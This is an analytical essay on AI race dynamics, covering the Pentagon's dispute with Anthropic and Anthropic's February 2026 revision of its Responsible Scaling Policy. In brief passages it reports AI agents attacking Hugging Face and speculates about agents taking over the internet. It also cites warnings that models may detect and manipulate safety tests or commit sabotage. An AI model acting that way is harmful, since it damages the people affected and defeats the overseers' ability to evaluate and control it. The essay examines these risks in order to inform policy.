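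The two cases concern different laws, which partly explains the results. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person." In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling instead of on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. CCIA, an industry group that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk.

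On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that American companies could otherwise face punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood then.

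We can learn more from this dispute about what rivalry does to a free society than about the race with China. Trump and Hegseth didn't mention China when they announced the ban. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses also doesn't prove that it planned to spy on Americans. Amodei acknowledges that the Constitution already forbids mass surveillance, though he doubts that the law covers everything AI will make possible.

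The government's response to the refusal is more worrying than its request. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the Pentagon could just not buy Claude if it didn't meet the Pentagon's needs. Hegseth went much further by trying to cut the company off from every military contractor. Threatening to compel an American company is a step toward China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. The emergency also influenced the courts. MeriTalk reported that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the ban, partly because it didn't want judges to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict."

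The episode also shows that one company's refusal offers little protection, because a buyer who doesn't want the limit can choose a seller who never had it. Hegseth's remark about other vendors describes this value erosion almost exactly. Anthropic told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

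Anthropic, however, was able to refuse the government publicly, sue it and win in one court. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google supported it in the appeal. A Chinese company that defied its government could expect nothing like this.

A reader can support both limits and still dislike a company setting them. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) points out that nobody voted for what the AI companies are building either. Amodei says that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, and has called for new laws on surveillance or even a constitutional amendment. If Congress wrote the two limits into law, "all lawful uses" would no longer include the uses they forbid, and the Pentagon would have no reason to prefer a supplier without those limits.

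### Defeat could destroy these values faster

A defender of racing can accept all these dangers and reply that defeat would be worse. France signed an armistice with Germany on 22 June 1940. On 10 July its parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers, and by October his government had barred Jews from most public offices. Britain fought on, and although it censored the press and imprisoned people without trial, it was still a democracy at the end of the war, which was a better outcome than France's.

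Amodei believes a similar choice may be coming. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he calls China's government autocratic, notes that it already runs a high-tech surveillance state, and writes that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." The gradual erosion of privacy at home could seem minor compared with that.

This reply is stronger against some safety measures than others. Suppose racing reduces the value of winning by a fifth, so A falls from 100 to 80. With the earlier numbers, racing then scores 62.7, which is still higher than the 57.2 for a long pause that the rival ignores, but well below the 76.1 for keeping the moderate safety measure. A person who fears defeat most therefore has a reason to reject the pause, but not to give up every limit.

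It also matters how likely defeat is and what it would involve. Falling a few months behind in AI is a different kind of loss from that of France, which surrendered after Germany had occupied Paris. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves. But he thinks Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world is "more asserted than demonstrated."

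Defenders can also point out that democracies sometimes give their wartime powers back. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939, mainly to organise conscription and rationing. By 1950 officials were using them for 39 purposes. That December Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman who had stopped his car. Judges upheld his conviction in 1951, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for routinely using a wartime law in peacetime. Winston Churchill's new government abolished the cards in February 1952.

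Britain took nearly seven years after the war to abolish its wartime identity cards, and it did so because people could see the power they were living under. Willcock knew that the policeman wanted his card, so he could refuse, and his refusal gave the judges a case to hear. Someone whose movements an AI system tracks through purchased data may never find out, and so can't refuse. A government that takes on such a power to win the AI race could make it easier to give up by disclosing it, letting a court review its use and setting an end date. Truman's Korean War emergency had no end date, and the powers that came with it lasted almost 28 years.

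## Judge a real case: Anthropic's promise to pause and its call to slow down

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough. It dropped the promise in February 2026, mainly because of a version of the race argument. The old and new policies are both public, and the man who led the rewrite has explained it at length, so a reader can check this decision against the seven premises in unusual detail.

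### The old and new wording

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's plan for handling catastrophic risks as it scales its models, which means making them more capable. The first version sorted models into "AI safety levels," loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each level. Anthropic (2023) also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its safeguards. The company said in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable part.

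Under this version, Anthropic could not use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. It wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It could imagine loosening its rules only in an "extreme emergency," such as when a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, and AI could help prevent it. Anthropic would then consult government authorities and make its case in public as far as possible.

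The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the wider wording, which said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small." OpenAI added its similar clause about careless rivals six months after Anthropic did.

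Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but wrote that it could not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own.

| Version | If the safeguards aren't ready | If rivals are careless |
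|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | Use equally strong temporary safeguards or withdraw the model; pause training of stronger models if security falls short | May lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and press for regulation |
| February 2026 | Publish the risk and explain why going ahead is justified | Promises to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its leading rivals have strong safeguards |

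The two promises to delay in the last row apply only to very powerful models, such as one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

### The reasons for the change

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately produce a result that none of them wants. If one developer paused while others carried on, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models."

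In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that they were safe. But passing didn't show that they were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. It no longer expected this, because the evidence was so unclear and the federal government was more interested in competitiveness.

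Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced a pause and badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models hadn't crossed it. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted staff to be able to report a danger without triggering a pause that he thought would do little good. He had pushed for the change for about a year. He denied that it was a response to high risk from current models.

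### What critics said in February

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them decided AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded that many people had understood it as a binding promise to pause even if competitors didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic's language had varied from the start. In 2023, it wrote "we commit to pause" in the policy, but wrote in the announcement that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause.

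Williams and Freund were at first mainly worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They came to view the change more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework."

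### The call to slow down

*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA* (Puel, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei thought it essentially impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he wanted to slow down, though by no more than the American lead over China. He said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

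His plan had three steps. First, every frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. They would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

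Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. Puel calls this the first time a laboratory had promised unilateral measures, though modest ones. But Anthropic had described its 2023 policy in the same way, so the value of the new commitment depends on whether it lasts longer than the old one did.

Neither essay brings back the promise to pause. In Part 2, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. The 2023 policy tied a pause to test results, whereas this assurance depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains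 that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Amodei wants Congress to base a law on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Developers must have their models tested and audited.
3. Embedded evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit must prevent AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself.
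5. Companies must pace the development of the most capable AI.

### The race to the top

Amodei justifies Anthropic's existence by saying it can start a "race to the top," in which companies compete to be safer. A company publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and its good practices attract staff, which gives competitors a reason to copy them. He says this is different from building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

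Some evidence supports this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and California, New York and the European Union have since required developers to publish such policies. But we don't know how many of these companies and governments would have acted anyway, and the story about recruits comes from the head of the company that benefits from it.

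Amodei admits "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company has more influence on other companies' safety practices, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's example lowers every developer's risk of catastrophe by three percentage points, while the faster pace leaves less time for safety work and raises the risk by two. Anthropic then reduces the risk overall, but it would increase the risk if the faster pace added four points instead. Amodei thinks the company's record supports the strategy. Rivals did copy some of its practices, but we can't tell from that record how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because Anthropic helped to build it.

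Influence can also work in reverse. If rivals copied Anthropic's promises in 2023, they may copy its decision to drop one.

### Critics from both sides

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks his commercial ambitions come first, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf's main objection is that an industry shouldn't design its own regulation. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks accept them only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff beside them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's funders pay them well, they won't be independent. He draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm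 that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. A legal requirement with public funding would answer much of this objection, and Amodei wants the law to require evaluators.

Leavy objects from the other side that slowing down would help China. His best evidence is that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months. That shows China is ahead in spreading its models, but Anthropic doesn't release open models, so the figure is weak evidence of how much a pause at Anthropic would hurt America.

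### Is there a race, and would losing it be so bad?

In February the rivals Anthropic worried about were other developers. It feared that careful companies would pause while careless ones raced ahead. It admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen," but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky wrote that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, but didn't name them. He also doubted that any frontier developer would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. Six months later OpenAI stopped work on Astra under its own safety framework. That pause may have been too short to prove Karnofsky wrong, but it shows that a competitor will sometimes stop without waiting for the others.

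By September Amodei was more concerned with China. Evidence that Chinese companies would carry on isn't evidence of what OpenAI or Google would do, so it can't fill the gap in the February argument.

The harm of losing also differs. In February Anthropic feared losing its influence and its ability to do safety research. The fear is plausible because safety researchers need very capable models to study. But in a footnote to Part 2, Amodei says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Anthropic would therefore have to show how far it could fall behind before it lost most of its influence.

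Amodei bases his case against losing to China on the danger of authoritarian AI. Bauschard finds a contradiction in this. If AI becomes powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances unimportant, he asks, why assume that the United States would still control it? Amodei would presumably answer that careful development makes control more likely, but then the United States needs time to develop AI carefully as well as a lead.

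### What would a pause cost, and would it change who wins?

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on how much its old policy would have held the company back. The policy's next level required protection against hackers working for foreign governments. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in the two years or so before models might reach that level, except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause.

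The announcement supports this with a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security grade, Level 5, is "currently not possible." But according to Williams and Freund, the old policy's next step required at least Level 4, so the RAND finding doesn't show that this step was impossible. Anthropic also says it put its present safeguards in place at reasonable cost, although they once looked demanding.

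A pause of several years would be longer than any company's lead, so it would very likely change who finishes first, but a shorter one might not. If Anthropic needed six weeks to finish a safeguard, its old policy would have required it to wait, and the new one usually wouldn't. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much a six-week delay would reduce its influence.

The new policy keeps a version of the rule about slowing down when ahead. Anthropic will delay a very powerful model if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. Karpf thinks Anthropic is winning the race, but a company a few weeks ahead of OpenAI would struggle to meet that condition. The promise may therefore never apply, even if Anthropic is in first place.

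A short pause would matter even less to the race with China. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. If he is right, export controls will do more to protect the American lead than refusing to pause for six weeks.

### Is the added danger smaller than the harm avoided?

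In February, Karnofsky didn't think current AI systems posed a high risk of catastrophe. If he was right, dropping the promise probably did little immediate harm. But he is an insider, and Anthropic's own tests of biological knowledge couldn't settle the question.

The new policy is less reassuring about the future. In it, Anthropic writes that a developer may at first rely heavily on what its models can't yet do to argue that they won't commit sabotage. It also warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If limited ability keeps the models safe, the risk will rise as they improve, which is when the old promise would have required a pause.

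Outside reviewers could check Anthropic's judgement, but the policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers very powerful models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In February, Anthropic said its models didn't yet require one, though it was running trials.

Karpf's doubts about evaluators apply here too. METR helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and Amodei names it as a possible embedded evaluator, so it isn't a complete outsider. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who writes that METR "is not meaningfully independent," that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

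In the policy and its announcement, Anthropic did not estimate how much a pause would lower the risk. The new policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by citing risks that other developers would create anyway. Suppose five developers each add two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that eight of the ten points would remain if it stopped. If all five continue for this reason, all ten points remain. Anthropic's 2023 footnote ruled out this reasoning. The new policy allows it if Anthropic compares itself with its competitors, describes its efforts to get regulation, and gets approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission.

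### Was there a better option?

Williams and Freund consider three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when the time came, kept it and used the exception for careless rivals, or dropped it openly. They prefer dropping it openly because the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They also suggest less demanding promises it could have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could also have promised to pause for a fixed period, such as two months, which would have limited what the company gave up while still giving governments a public warning.

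Karnofsky would reply to the last idea that a pause works as a warning only if the evidence of danger is convincing. He expected a long period in which Anthropic couldn't prove its models either safe or dangerous, and he thought a pause during that period would look like a false alarm.

An agreement to slow down together looked more realistic by September, when Altman and Musk supported Amodei's call. Karnofsky had written in February that he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. The White House accord brought in outside auditors but not the main thing Amodei asked for, a limit on speed. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the new dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify an agreement.

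### Do the objections from principle and from values apply?

Anthropic's policy weighs risks against benefits, and its risk reports must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the dangers. People who believe in constraints will ask who agreed to this exchange and who receives the benefits, and approval by Anthropic's board and trust doesn't settle either question. Their objection applies fully to the permission Anthropic gave itself to continue if the risk becomes high, but only weakly to what it had done by February, because it had kept its safeguards and thought the risk was low.

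The old exception was close to Walzer's supreme emergency because it required an imminent catastrophe and a reckless enemy, whereas ordinary competition is enough under the new policy.

Anthropic also broke its promise. A consequentialist will weigh the loss of trust against the good that breaking it does. Others think only the people who were promised something can release someone from the promise, and Anthropic made this one to the public. Anthropic's defenders can answer that the 2023 policy included a published procedure for changing it, so the company promised less than many people believed.

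One test of a company's values when it drops a limit is whether it would restore the limit if its rivals accepted it too. Anthropic says it would delay its most powerful models to match rivals with strong safeguards, which suggests that it dropped the promise because of competition. But Karnofsky also thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea, which is a change of view. Competition hasn't made Anthropic drop every limit, either. On the day the new policy took effect, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its two remaining restrictions on military use, and it refused.

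### Where two careful readers could differ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real pause by Anthropic would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and that the old policy's pressure to understate danger raised it by 0.2 points. Keeping the promise in the policy was then worthwhile if there was more than a 20% chance that Anthropic would have honoured it. A reader who puts that chance at 5% will prefer the new policy, as Williams and Freund did on balance, while one who puts it at 40% will prefer the old one.

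They could also disagree about whether a pause would lower the risk. If Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals, a long pause might let a less careful company take the lead, and a promise Anthropic was sure to keep would be more dangerous than one it would break. To settle this, a reader would need thorough reviews of how careful Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the others are, by evaluators none of those companies could dismiss.
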